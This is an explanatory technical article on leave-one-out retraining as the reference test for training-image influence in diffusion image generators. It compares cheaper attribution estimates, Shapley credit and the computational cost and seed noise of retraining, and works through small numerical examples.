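# Leave-one-out retraining as the test of training-image influence in image generators, and how closely cheaper estimates match it

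## What does it mean for a training image to influence a generated one?

An image generator produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Training data attribution is the attempt to trace a new picture back to that collection by scoring how much the model's output depends on each training example. The most direct way to test whether a single image mattered is to remove it, train the model again and compare the result with the original model. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining and judge methods that need less computation against it.

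This procedure is hard to carry out. Each retraining tests only one image, and some commercial generators have trained on around a billion. The resulting change is also often smaller than the difference between two training runs on the same data. Much of the work in the field therefore consists of trying to predict the result of retraining without doing it. Understanding what such a prediction has to get right requires knowing roughly how the generators work.

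### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Most research on attribution for images concerns diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing noise in many small steps. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the standard method. At each training step, the program picks a training image and a noise level *t* between 1 and *T* (1,000 in that paper), draws an array of random numbers the size of the image, and mixes the two. At the lowest noise level, the mixture is almost all image. At the highest, the program multiplies the image by less than one hundredth before adding the noise, and a viewer would see only static. A neural network takes the mixture and the noise level and predicts the noise. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error.

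That error is the denoising loss. For an image $x$ and parameters $\theta$ it is

$$\ell(\theta, x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of it. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains in the mixture, and falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. The squared double bars sum the squared errors over all pixels, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over noise levels and draws of noise. The loss is therefore the network's average squared error in predicting the noise added to $x$.

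Training looks for the parameters that make this loss small across the whole collection of $N$ images. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, write the quantity to minimise as a plain average:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, x_n)$$

Each training image is one term in this sum, and removing the image deletes the term. But all the terms share a single set of parameters. Dai and Gifford (2026) note in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* that ordinary training entangles every parameter with every training example, so nobody can identify the part of a finished model that came from one image.

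To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts part of that prediction and adds a little fresh noise. After the last step, a clean picture remains. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt.

There is a second description of the same process, which some of the mathematics of attribution relies on. At each noise level, some noisy images are more probable than others. Write $p_t(x)$ for the probability density of a noisy image $x$. The score is the gradient $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the direction in which a noisy image should move to become more probable. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that the best possible noise prediction is this same quantity with its sign flipped and its length rescaled:

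$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x) = -\frac{\epsilon^*(x,t)}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\epsilon^*$ is the ideal prediction and $\sigma_t$ the size of the noise. A network that has learned to predict noise has therefore learned an approximation to the score, and generation consists of following it. (An attribution score is something else entirely: the number that an attribution method gives to a training image.)

Leaving an image out of training could alter a generated picture by changing the model's parameters. The new parameters change the predicted noise, and those changes accumulate from step to step.

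### The sampling seed and the training seed

A generated picture depends on two random seeds. The sampling seed is the random noise from which a model generates one picture, made up of the initial static and any noise added between steps. The training seed covers the random choices of one training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) gives the two separate symbols in its definition of a removal. The distinction matters because an experimenter can reuse a sampling seed exactly, but a training run without one image cannot exactly repeat the run that had it. Even with the same starting weights and the same shuffling, the contents of some batches differ.

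The same model produces a different picture when the sampling seed changes. Murata and colleagues measured the size of such changes by comparing numerical descriptions of the pictures from DINOv2, an image-recognition network. Changing only the seed moved the pictures by a distance of 0.17, while removing a contributor whose work was unrelated to the prompt moved them by at most 0.025. Comparing two models on different seeds would therefore mostly measure the effect of the seeds.

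Two networks trained with different seeds, and so from different starting weights, very often turn the same static into the same picture. In *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues independently trained many diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. From one sampling seed, these models produced nearly indistinguishable images. The same paper found a weaker version of the effect among released checkpoints of Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, but this is weaker evidence because later checkpoints in that family continue the training of earlier ones. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) extends the finding to models of different designs and to generators that take a condition such as a class label.

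This regularity makes it sensible to compare images from two separately trained models. But it may also make the influence of a single training image hard to detect. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) discarded a random 40% of the training data, retrained from scratch, and still got strikingly similar images from the same sampling seeds. They show examples but give no rate, so it is unclear how often this happens. If an image can change so little when 40% of the data is removed, the effect of removing one training image may be very hard to see.

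### Resemblance and dependence

Saying that a training image influenced a generated one can mean that the two look alike (resemblance) or that the output would have been different without the training image (dependence). Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, call the corresponding research traditions visual analysis and counterfactual analysis.

Measuring resemblance takes little computation. An image encoder such as CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, turns the generated picture and every training image into lists of numbers. A program then ranks the training images by how close their lists are to the generated picture's. This works on very large collections and needs no retraining.

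Similarity to a training image cannot show that a generated image depends on it, because the comparison doesn't take the generator's training into account. A photo taken yesterday on a phone can be as similar to a training image as any generated picture is, and nobody would conclude that the training image had influenced the phone. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same point about text. Its "corroborative" attributions match an output to sources with the same content, and they stay valid if a different model produces that output. Its "contributive" attributions concern whether the output would change if the source had been missing from training, so they are specific to one model.

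Redundancy is the usual reason a training image can resemble a generated one without influencing it. Suppose a generator draws a lighthouse at dusk and the training set contains a very similar photograph. If the set also contains four hundred other lighthouses and thousands of other dusk scenes, the network may learn the same thing without that photograph. Murata and colleagues deliberately created such a case by giving their generator two near-identical sources for the same invented character. Both sources resembled the output about equally well, but the character still appeared when they removed either one. It disappeared only when they removed both.

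A training image can also influence a generated picture that doesn't resemble it. For example, a model might learn from a photograph how wet stone reflects light and use that in a picture of something else. In their 2026 paper, Dai and Gifford caution that the absence of visible copying does not rule out such influence, and that only a counterfactual comparison could detect it. They also found that some generated pictures barely changed after they removed all the work of the artist who made the closest match in the training set.

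Resemblance can still be useful evidence of influence. When a model reproduces a training image outright, the likeness is a strong clue to the picture's source. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) tested this clue under favourable conditions in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. They trained a finished generator a little further on one chosen image, or on a handful in the same style, so that those images were certain to have influenced the new outputs. Rankings by visual similarity then picked out the chosen images well above chance. But those images had far more influence than one image among millions normally has, and Wang and colleagues themselves write that "assessing visual similarity is not equivalent to attributing data influence".

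### A comparison of two models

A training image influences a generated one if the model would have generated something different without that image in its training data. Testing this takes two models, one trained on everything and the other on everything except the image in question. Both generate from the same prompt and sampling seed, and if their pictures differ by more than chance would produce, the training image influenced the result. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) gives this leave-one-out comparison as the direct counterfactual definition of a training example's contribution, measured as the difference between a number computed from each model. That number can be the loss on the generated image, or the comparison can use the pictures themselves.

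The comparison is reliable only to the extent that everything else about training is held fixed. For one set of small experiments, Dai and Gifford gave every retrained model the same initial parameters and the same order of batches, and replaced the removed image with an all-black one so that the rest of the data kept its position. Few experiments are that strict, and the effects of any remaining differences in the training seed will look like effects of removing the image.

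The same comparison works for groups of images, such as all the photographs of one person or all the paintings of one artist. *GUDA* (2026) uses the word "counterfactual" in a practical sense, to mean a comparison between models trained with and without a group, and makes no claim about a deeper causal structure. This sense of the word also suits single images.

### Who wants to know

Researchers want attribution so they can explain a model's behaviour by pointing to the data behind it, find examples planted to corrupt a model, or check whether a model has memorised private pictures. People who curate training sets want it so they can correct a generator's output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that if a generator keeps producing something undesirable, it would help to identify the training images responsible and perhaps remove them. A rough ranking is enough for a curator, because wrongly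 discarding a few images does little harm.

Artists and courts need more than that. Copyrighted works make up a significant part of the data used to train commercial generators, and this has led to lawsuits. According to the law professor James Grimmelmann, quoted in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), if attribution worked, a court could reliably determine whether a similarity came from copying or from coincidence. A dispute of this kind concerns one picture and one artist's work, so a method that is right on average may be no use. Dai and Gifford suggest that if removing a work from the training set changes nothing, this would seem to refute "access", one of the things a plaintiff must show to establish infringement. That is open to argument, because access ordinarily means the opportunity to copy, and a work in the training set offered that opportunity whether or not it had any effect.

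Some platforms would like to pay contributors. Serrà and colleagues mention dividing royalties from generated music, and Murata and colleagues describe a platform that has to identify the sources an output drew on before it can compensate them. Payment requires amounts as well as a ranking, and a strict leave-one-out rule gives odd results. Under that rule, the contributors of the two near-identical sources above would each receive very little, because removing one source leaves the other in the training set, although together the two supplied the character.

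All of these people would need many leave-one-out retraining runs, and even one run takes a lot of compute for a large generator. Three families of methods are meant to avoid these runs. First-order estimates, such as the well-known influence function, use the gradients and curvature of the training loss to predict how the finished model would change if one image's term were removed from that loss. Ablation starts with a generator made of parts trained on different subsets of the data, and switches off the parts trained on a given image. Unlearning trains a finished model further until it loses what it learned from chosen data.

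## What does leave-one-out retraining measure?

The cheaper methods all try to predict one quantity, the removal effect of a training image. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model trained on the complete set, and $\theta_{-i}$ those of a model trained on everything except image $i$. Let $f$ be the measurement, which can be anything an experimenter computes from a model, such as its loss on one generated picture. The removal effect is

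$$\Delta_i = f(\theta) - f(\theta_{-i})$$

If $f$ is a loss, a negative value means that training on image $i$ lowered the loss. The formula doesn't specify what $f$ is, what happens to image $i$, or which training runs produce the two models. These choices can reverse the ranking of two training images, even in a model small enough to solve by hand.

### Three training points

Suppose the training set consists of the numbers -1, 0 and 3 instead of images. The model receives a noisy input of 2.5, made by adding noise of size 1 to one of these numbers, and has to estimate the original. Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, use a known closed-form solution to this problem. The ideal denoiser returns a weighted average of the training points, in which nearer points count for more:

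$$D(z)=\sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-(z-x_i)^2/2}}{\sum_j e^{-(z-x_j)^2/2}}$$

For the input 2.5, the weights of -1, 0 and 3 are about 0.002, 0.047 and 0.950, so the output is 2.85. (Estimating the clean point is equivalent to predicting the noise, which is the input minus the estimate. At this noise level the score is the output minus the input, or 0.35.)

Retraining takes no work here, because the ideal denoiser for the smaller set is the same formula with one point left out. The remaining weights must again add up to 1, so each of them is divided by $1-w_i$. That gives the new output, and subtracting the old one gives the exact change:

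$$D_{-i}=\frac{D-w_i x_i}{1-w_i}, \qquad D_{-i}-D=\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,(D-x_i)$$

The table lists the result for each point and the change in the log-probability of the noisy input. Both changes are "after minus before", so the removal effects have the opposite sign.

| Point removed | Weight | New output | Change in output | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.002 | 2.86 | +0.01 | +0.40 |
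| 0 | 0.047 | 2.99 | +0.14 | +0.36 |
| 3 | 0.950 | -0.05 | -2.90 | -2.60 |

The change depends on a point's weight and its distance from the output. The point 3 is only 0.15 from the output, but its factor $w/(1-w)$ is about 19 because almost no other points support an answer in that region. The point 0 is much further away and has a factor of 0.05.

Real networks fit their training data less closely than this. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a generator following the ideal score would reproduce its training images exactly. A useful generator has to depart from that score, and one training image will usually affect it much less than the point 3 does here.

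### What to measure

For the input 2.5, removing the point 0 changes the output about fifteen times as much as removing -1, but removing -1 changes the log-probability slightly more. This happens because probabilities must add up to one, so removing any of the three points raises the share of each remaining point from a third to a half. The point -1 contributed almost nothing near 2.5, so little is lost to offset that increase. This side effect shrinks as the training set grows, but the changes in output and log-probability still measure different things.

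For a diffusion model, the most common measurement is the denoising loss on the generated picture. Computing it takes only forward passes through the network, and training already minimises it, so its gradients are readily available. But it measures what the model generates only indirectly. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, object that a shift in the loss need not reflect a shift in the output. The model's prediction can also change without changing the loss. Because the loss squares the error, it stays the same if a prediction moves from slightly too high to too low by the same amount.

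Log-probability measures how likely the model is to generate a given image. It is hard to compute for a diffusion model, so researchers often use the loss instead. Sule and colleagues show that if the loss weights the noise levels in a particular way, it equals the negative log-probability up to a constant and a gap that depends on how consistent the network's learned scores are with one another. Removing a training image can change this gap as well as the loss. In their experiments, they assumed that the gap stayed bounded and tracked the loss.

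The generated picture itself is closer to what an artist or a court would want to know about. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Dai and Gifford, 2023) compares it with the picture generated from the same sampling seed by a model that was not trained on the image in question. This comparison requires choosing a measure of distance between pictures. Moving an object slightly to the left increases a distance between pixels, but may not affect a distance computed by an image-recognition network.

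Liu and colleagues instead measure the score near the generated picture. They add noise to the finished picture $\hat{x}$ at many levels and average the squared difference between the scores of the two models:

$$\tau_i=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\left[\left\| s_{\theta}(\hat{x}_{\sigma,n};\sigma)-s_{\theta_{-i}}(\hat{x}_{\sigma,n};\sigma)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level and $n$ is the noise. The argument for this measurement is that generation follows the score, so removing an image can change the picture mainly by changing the score along the way. In the three-point example, the score changes by exactly as much as the output, which gives a squared difference of 8.4 for the point 3 and 0.02 for the point 0. Because the difference is squared, the result measures how strongly an image mattered but not in which direction. It also covers only the region around the finished picture,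 and two models that differ only slightly there could still move the same static toward different pictures early in generation.

### What to hold fixed

An experimenter can remove an image by deleting it or by putting something else in its place, as Dai and Gifford did with their all-black images. The substitute is also a training image, so strictly speaking, replacement measures the effect of exchanging one image for another. Suppose that 0 stands for a blank in the three-point example. Deleting -1 raises the output by 0.01, whereas replacing it with a second 0 lowers the output by 0.12. The blank is nearer to the input than -1 was, so it affects the output more. Among thousands of photographs, one black image should matter little except to very dark outputs.

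Unlike the ideal denoiser, a neural network depends on a training seed, so an experimenter can either compare two particular runs or average over many. Comparing two runs measures the image's effect on one model, perhaps the one that a company has released, while averaging measures its effect on a typical model that the training procedure might produce. A court would presumably care about the released model, whereas someone deciding which data to buy for the next model would care about the average. Averaging also reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but it requires many more of them.

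The effect of removing an image also depends on when training stops. Sule and colleagues trained diffusion models on 128 and 1,024 photographs, then trained them again without the ten images that the original models had memorised most. They removed all ten together because training a separate model for each image would have taken too much computation. Early in training, the original model's loss on those ten images fell sharply below that of the model trained without them. The difference then levelled off, and it widened again when nearly everything the model generated was a copy of a training image. The training sets were tiny and the images were chosen for being memorised, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to ordinary models.

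### How much more probable does training on an image make it?

Researchers measured removal effects in image generators before diffusion models became the standard. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, adapted a measure that Vitaly Feldman had proposed for classifiers. They asked how much more probable a training image becomes when the model has trained on it:

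$$M_i=\log P(x_i \mid \text{all data})-\log P(x_i \mid \text{all data except } x_i)$$

$P$ is the probability that a model assigns to the image, averaged over training seeds. A value of 10 means that including the image in training makes it about 22,000 times as probable. A value of 0 means that removing it makes no difference, and a negative value means that the image is more probable when the model is trained without it. This is the removal effect measured by the log-probability of the training image itself. It can show that a model depends on an image to represent that image, but not whether the image influenced any particular generated picture.

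Calculating $M_i$ directly would take several training runs for every image. Van den Burg and Williams instead split the data at random into ten equal parts and trained ten models, each without one part. They did this ten times with new splits, for 100 models in total. Every image was in the training set of 90 models and absent from 10, and the estimate compares the image's average probability in the two groups. Because all the images share the same 100 models, the main experiments took only about 200 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

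The drawback is that "without image $i$" now means without a tenth of the data. The estimate may also be biased because it averages probabilities before taking the logarithm. When log-probabilities differ by dozens from run to run, the run with the highest probability dominates the average. The best of the 90 runs trained with an image will tend to beat the best of the 10 trained without it, so an image with no influence at all could get a positive value. Sule and colleagues define the same quantity for diffusion models but average the logarithms, which avoids this problem.

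Van den Burg and Williams trained variational autoencoders, an older type of generator that compresses an image into a short code and learns to reconstruct the image from it. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity faces), all at 32 by 32 pixels. On CIFAR-10 the values ran from about -180 to 900, with a median of 97. On CelebA they reached 6,500, with a median of about 60. These values are extremely large when taken as multipliers because a colour image of this size consists of 3,072 numbers, and a slightly better fit to each of them multiplies up. A value of 97 comes to about 0.03 per number. The values aren't comparable between datasets, and van den Burg and Williams don't settle what should count as high.

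The most memorised images often had ordinary probabilities once they were in the training set. This was true of more than half of the 5% of CelebA images with the highest memorisation values. One handwritten digit had a log-probability of about -178 under models that hadn't seen it and -97 under models that had. The second figure was about average for images of that digit, so nobody would have picked this one out by looking only at the finished model.

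Two common checks for memorisation also failed to find these images. The first looks for overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data, but high values of $M_i$ appeared before any such difference did. They also remained, at a lower level, when a smaller learning rate removed the difference entirely. The second looks for generated samples unusually close to a training image, but the distance to the nearest sample did not correlate strongly with $M_i$. This is some evidence that resemblance does not reliably indicate dependence in real generators, although the distance used was between pixels, a crude measure of resemblance.

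The same formula is also related to differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$. Van den Burg and Williams note that training with this guarantee would keep every $M_i$ at or below $\varepsilon$. Low values of $M_i$ don't prove that the guarantee holds, because they don't rule out larger changes in probability at images outside the training set.

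### Images that can stand in for each other

If we add a second copy of the point 3 to the example, so that the training set is -1, 0, 3 and 3, the output for 2.5 becomes 2.92. Removing either copy alone changes the output by only -0.07, but removing both changes it by -2.97. The two separate effects add up to about 5% of the joint effect.

The two small numbers are correct, because leave-one-out retraining measures what an image adds when all the others are present, and the second copy adds very little to the first. But it would be a serious mistake to conclude from them that 3 hardly matters to this output. The same problem arises with images in the case of Murata and colleagues' invented character, which has two near-identical sources. In a large collection, nobody can list in advance which images can replace one another.

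This is a particular problem because models tend to reproduce images that occur many times in the training data. Van den Burg and Williams found that CIFAR-10 contains several slightly different versions of certain car photographs, and that those cars appear among the samples in well-known papers on diffusion models, including the one by Ho and colleagues. An artist who found their own photograph in such a sample would have strong reason to suspect copying, yet retraining without one version of it might show almost no effect.

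A with-or-without comparison gives a low value to content that appears many times in the training data. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) treats this as an advantage. Searching generated text for passages from the training data mostly turns up text that occurs thousands of times, such as boilerplate, which researchers otherwise need rules of thumb to filter out. The comparison leaves the rare information that a model could only have learned from one place. This is the right behaviour for finding private data, but it is hard to defend for deciding whom to credit or pay.

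### The Shapley value

The usual proposal for sharing credit is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that contributors join the training set one by one in a random order. Each one's Shapley value is the average change in the measurement when they join:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[f(\theta_{S\cup i})-f(\theta_S)\right]$$

The sum runs over every group $S$ of the other contributors, $n$ is the number of contributors, and $\theta_S$ is a model trained only on that group's data. Leave-one-out retraining uses only the term in which $S$ contains all the other contributors.

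In the example, suppose that -1 and 0 are always present and the two copies of 3 can be added in either order. The first copy added raises the output by 2.90 and the second by 0.07, so each copy has a Shapley value of about 1.5, and the two values add up to the full 2.97. According to *Data Banzhaf* (2022), the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the credits add up to the total, contributors that always make the same difference get the same credit, a contributor that never makes a difference gets nothing, and credits for two measurements can be added together.

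Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, compared the two rules by retraining. Their contributors were the 20 image classes of a CIFAR subset (standing for the people who had labelled them), 50 celebrities and 258 painters. They measured each model as a whole, using image quality for the CIFAR classes, diversity of faces for the celebrities and an automatic rating of beauty for the painters. To test a rule, they retrained models on random halves of the contributors and predicted each model's measurement by adding up the credits of the contributors it included. The table gives the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual measurements.

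| Contributors | LDS, leave-one-out | LDS, Shapley value | Subsets trained for Shapley | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 image classes | 0.31 | 0.71 | 500 | 4.3 days |
| 50 celebrities | -0.01 | 0.29 | 500 | 10.4 days |
| 258 painters | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1,000 | 17.1 days |

The Shapley value clearly predicts better, but the test favors it because half the contributors are missing, and leave-one-out credits describe small changes to the complete set. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since leave-one-out did worse for the 20 classes when fewer contributors were missing, falling to 0.14 with three quarters present. Random variation between runs is another likely cause. Leave-one-out credits for 20 classes require only 21 models, so each credit comes from one comparison, whereas the Shapley estimates use hundreds of models.

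An exact calculation would require training a model on every possible group of contributors, which is over a million models for 20 contributors, so Lin and colleagues sampled 500 or 1,000 groups. They also tried removing many of the network's parameters and briefly training the rest on each group. This cut the time to less than a day for each dataset and gave an LDS of 0.61 for the 20 classes.

The shortcut isn't always accurate. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) tested it again in *SurrogateSHAP*, on the 20 classes with a generator that takes the class as an input, and it scored 0.40, against 0.48 for leave-one-out retraining. On a second measure of image quality, the shortcut's predictions were negatively correlated with the truth. Their own method scored 0.80 on the first measure and needs no retraining. It imitates a model trained on some of the contributors by giving the full model only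 those contributors' prompts, which takes about 11 minutes per group instead of 234. But it assumes that the pictures for one contributor's prompt stay the same when everyone else's data is removed. That may be acceptable for estimating a model's overall quality, but the method can't show whether one painter's work influenced a picture made with another painter's name, because it assumes there is no such influence.

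Duplicates are a problem for the Shapley value too. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) describes a company that copies an entire dataset and submits the copy as its own. The Shapley value gives identical data identical credit, so the company gets half the value despite adding nothing. Leave-one-out retraining would give almost no credit to either the company or the original creators. Deciding which of them deserves the credit requires knowing who made the data first, which retraining cannot show.

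All of these results concern contributors with many images each and properties of a whole model. Crediting individual training images for a single generated picture would mean separating the effects of 10,000 images in the CIFAR subset instead of 20 contributors, and a sample of 500 groups would be far too small for that.

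## What does leave-one-out retraining cost, and how noisy is its answer?

Measuring the removal effect of every image in a training set of $N$ images requires training $N+1$ models, one on the complete set and one for each image left out. This training only has to be done once, because the same models can be used for any number of generated pictures, although every model has to generate each picture again. Measuring the effect of a single training image requires only two models, or one new model if the one trained on the complete set already exists. But even that comparison may be inconclusive, because two models trained on exactly the same images also differ from each other.

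### The number of training runs

Dai and Gifford trained their diffusion models on 15 desktop graphics cards. A model of handwritten digits took a few hours to train, and a model of 50,000 paintings from the ArtBench collection took a few days. The table shows how long a full set of leave-one-out models on 50,000 images would take if "a few" means three and each model trains on one card.

| Images | Time per model | 50,001 models on one card | On 15 cards | On 15 cards, five training seeds |
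|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 hours | 17 years | 1.1 years | 6 years |
| Paintings | 3 days | 411 years | 27 years | 137 years |

These models are small compared with Stable Diffusion. Its developers estimate that training the first version took about 150,000 hours on A100 cards, which are much faster than the ones Dai and Gifford used. That is 17 years on one card. Training the 50,001 painting models would take 24 times as many card-hours as training Stable Diffusion once. Retraining a model like Stable Diffusion without each of a billion images in turn would take about 17 billion years on one card. A company could afford to retrain once without a disputed picture, but could not rank its whole training set this way.

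Removing images in pairs would help find near-duplicates that can replace each other in training, but 50,000 images make about 1.25 billion pairs, and each pair needs its own retrained model.

Leave-one-out effects take little computation for some kinds of model. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a vote among the most similar training images. The effect of removing one image can be worked out from a sorted list, much as the effects in the three-point example were worked out from a formula. Some researchers substitute this classifier for a neural network that is too slow to retrain, and report similar rankings on several tasks. For an image generator, the substitute would amount to ranking training images by how closely they resemble the generated image.

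Another shortcut is to start from the finished model and train it a little longer without the image. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that any change may come from the extra training rather than the missing image, especially if the model was still improving. The finished model has also learned from the image already, and a short extra run may not undo that.

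### Two runs on the same data

Changing the training seed usually changes the measurement, even if the data stay the same. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much leave-one-out retraining depends on the seed. They trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and the letter A from the letter B, with 800 to 1,000 training images for each task. For each of 200 test images, they measured how much the loss changed when they removed each training image in turn. Every retrained model started from the same initial weights as its original. They repeated the experiment from different initial weights and compared the two lists of removal effects.

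The lists were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04 for the digits and 0.01 for the letters. Of the images in the top 10% under one set of initial weights, 19% (digits) and 12% (letters) were also in the top 10% under another, compared with 10% expected by chance. Keeping the initial weights and changing only the order of the data gave correlations of 0.11 for the digits and less than 0.01 for the letters. A curator who discarded the images that appeared most harmful in one such experiment would have little reason to expect the next model to be better.

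K and Søgaard's remedy is to average. If $\xi$ stands for the training seed, the expected leave-one-out effect of image $i$ is

$$\bar\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(\theta(\xi))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(\theta_{-i}(\xi))\big]$$

where $\theta(\xi)$ are the parameters that training with seed $\xi$ produces. Nobody can compute these averages exactly, so in practice an experimenter trains several models with the image and several without it, and subtracts one mean from the other.

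### How many runs does the average take?

That depends on how large the effect is compared with the ordinary variation between runs. Suppose the loss on a generated picture varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and removing an image shifts the mean by $\delta$. With $n$ independent runs in each group, the difference between the two means has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift in a test at the 5% level, $\delta$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the level of the test and 0.84 for the chance of success). Solving for $n$ gives

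$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\delta/\sigma)^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{(\delta/\sigma)^2}$$

If the shift is 1% of the standard deviation, $n$ is about 157,000, so the experiment takes 157,000 runs with the image and another 157,000 without it. At three days per run, testing one painting on one card would take about 2,600 years.

If the experimenter removes 100 images whose effects all point in the same direction, the total shift is as large as the standard deviation, and about 16 runs in each group are enough to detect it. If the effects have random signs, their sum is typically only about ten times as large as a single effect, and detecting it takes about 1,570 runs in each group. Group removal looks even better for near-duplicates, because their joint effect can be far larger than the sum of their separate effects.

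Testing a whole training set this way also produces false alarms. If none of 50,000 images had any effect, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 2,500 of them as influential.

The 1% figure is only an assumption, but a measurement in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) allows a rough check. They trained an image classifier on many random subsets of CIFAR-10, several times on each subset. The variance between training seeds was 3.43 times the variance from the choice of subset. If each subset contained half of the 50,000 images and the effects of single images add up, the choice of subset produces $N/4$, or 12,500, times as much variance as the choice of a single image to remove. The seed variance would then be about 43,000 times the variance of single-removal effects, which puts a typical effect at roughly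 0.5% of the standard deviation between seeds. For this classifier, 1% is, if anything, too high.

Vary and colleagues found less noise in two text models. The ratio was 0.19 for a text classifier and 0.39 for a language model, compared with 3.43 for the image classifier. In earlier work with the same two text models, every run started from the same pretrained weights, which may explain much of the difference. If so, experiments that adapt an existing image generator to new pictures should be less noisy than those that train one from scratch.

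### Noise in experiments with single examples

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested how often the effect of a single training example stands out from the noise. To limit computation, they used a small two-layer classifier and only 150 training images of three handwritten digits and 500 from CIFAR-10. They trained ten models with each training image and ten without it, and took five versions of each model from late in training. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce an average effect at least as large as the one observed.

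| Training images | P-value, initial weights vary | P-value, only the data order varies |
|---|---|---|
| 150 digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 0.692 | 0.487 |

These p-values are averages over all the combinations, and researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05. The value of 0.692 is strangely high, because p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5 even if no image had any effect. The test probably overstates the noise, because it treats the models trained with and without an image as unrelated. They appear to have shared their starting weights, which makes their losses vary together. Most of the noise for the digits came from these initial weights.

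Effects were less reliable in more complex models. With the initial weights held fixed, the average p-value for the digits rose from 0.025 to 0.370 when Nguyen and colleagues added a third layer to the network. It was 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger network of a different design. This is discouraging for image generators, which are more complex than any of these models.

Some combinations had clear effects in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend judging attribution methods only on those. This test is reasonable, but finding the clear cases takes the same retraining that the methods are supposed to replace.

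Nguyen and colleagues also found that some faster methods give much steadier answers than retraining. One compares the directions in which a training image and a test image would each change the model's parameters. Its average p-value on the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for retraining. They call this overconfidence. That could be right, since a method that ignored training altogether would be perfectly steady, but a good estimate of the expected effect should also vary less than the result of one retraining. In the same experiments, none of the faster methods had average estimates that correlated with the average effects of retraining, so there is no evidence that this method was steady because it estimated the expected effect well.

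Bae and colleagues found a similar result when they measured the LDS (the rank correlation with retraining) of several attribution methods, including influence functions, using subsets that contained different shares of the training data. The correlation dropped sharply for every method when the subsets lacked only one example.

A sharp drop is what noise alone would produce. Vary and colleagues give the relation between the correlation an experimenter measures and the one that noise-free retraining would show:

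$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the ratio of seed variance to the variance of the effects, and $R$ is the number of runs averaged for each subset. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves almost the same way. Bae and colleagues averaged 20 runs per subset for their CIFAR-10 classifier. With that many runs and the rough estimate of 43,000 for $\lambda$, even a perfect prediction of the effects of removing single images would have a correlation of only about 0.02 with the measured effects. Reaching 0.9 would take about 180,000 runs for each removed image. The low scores therefore cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones.

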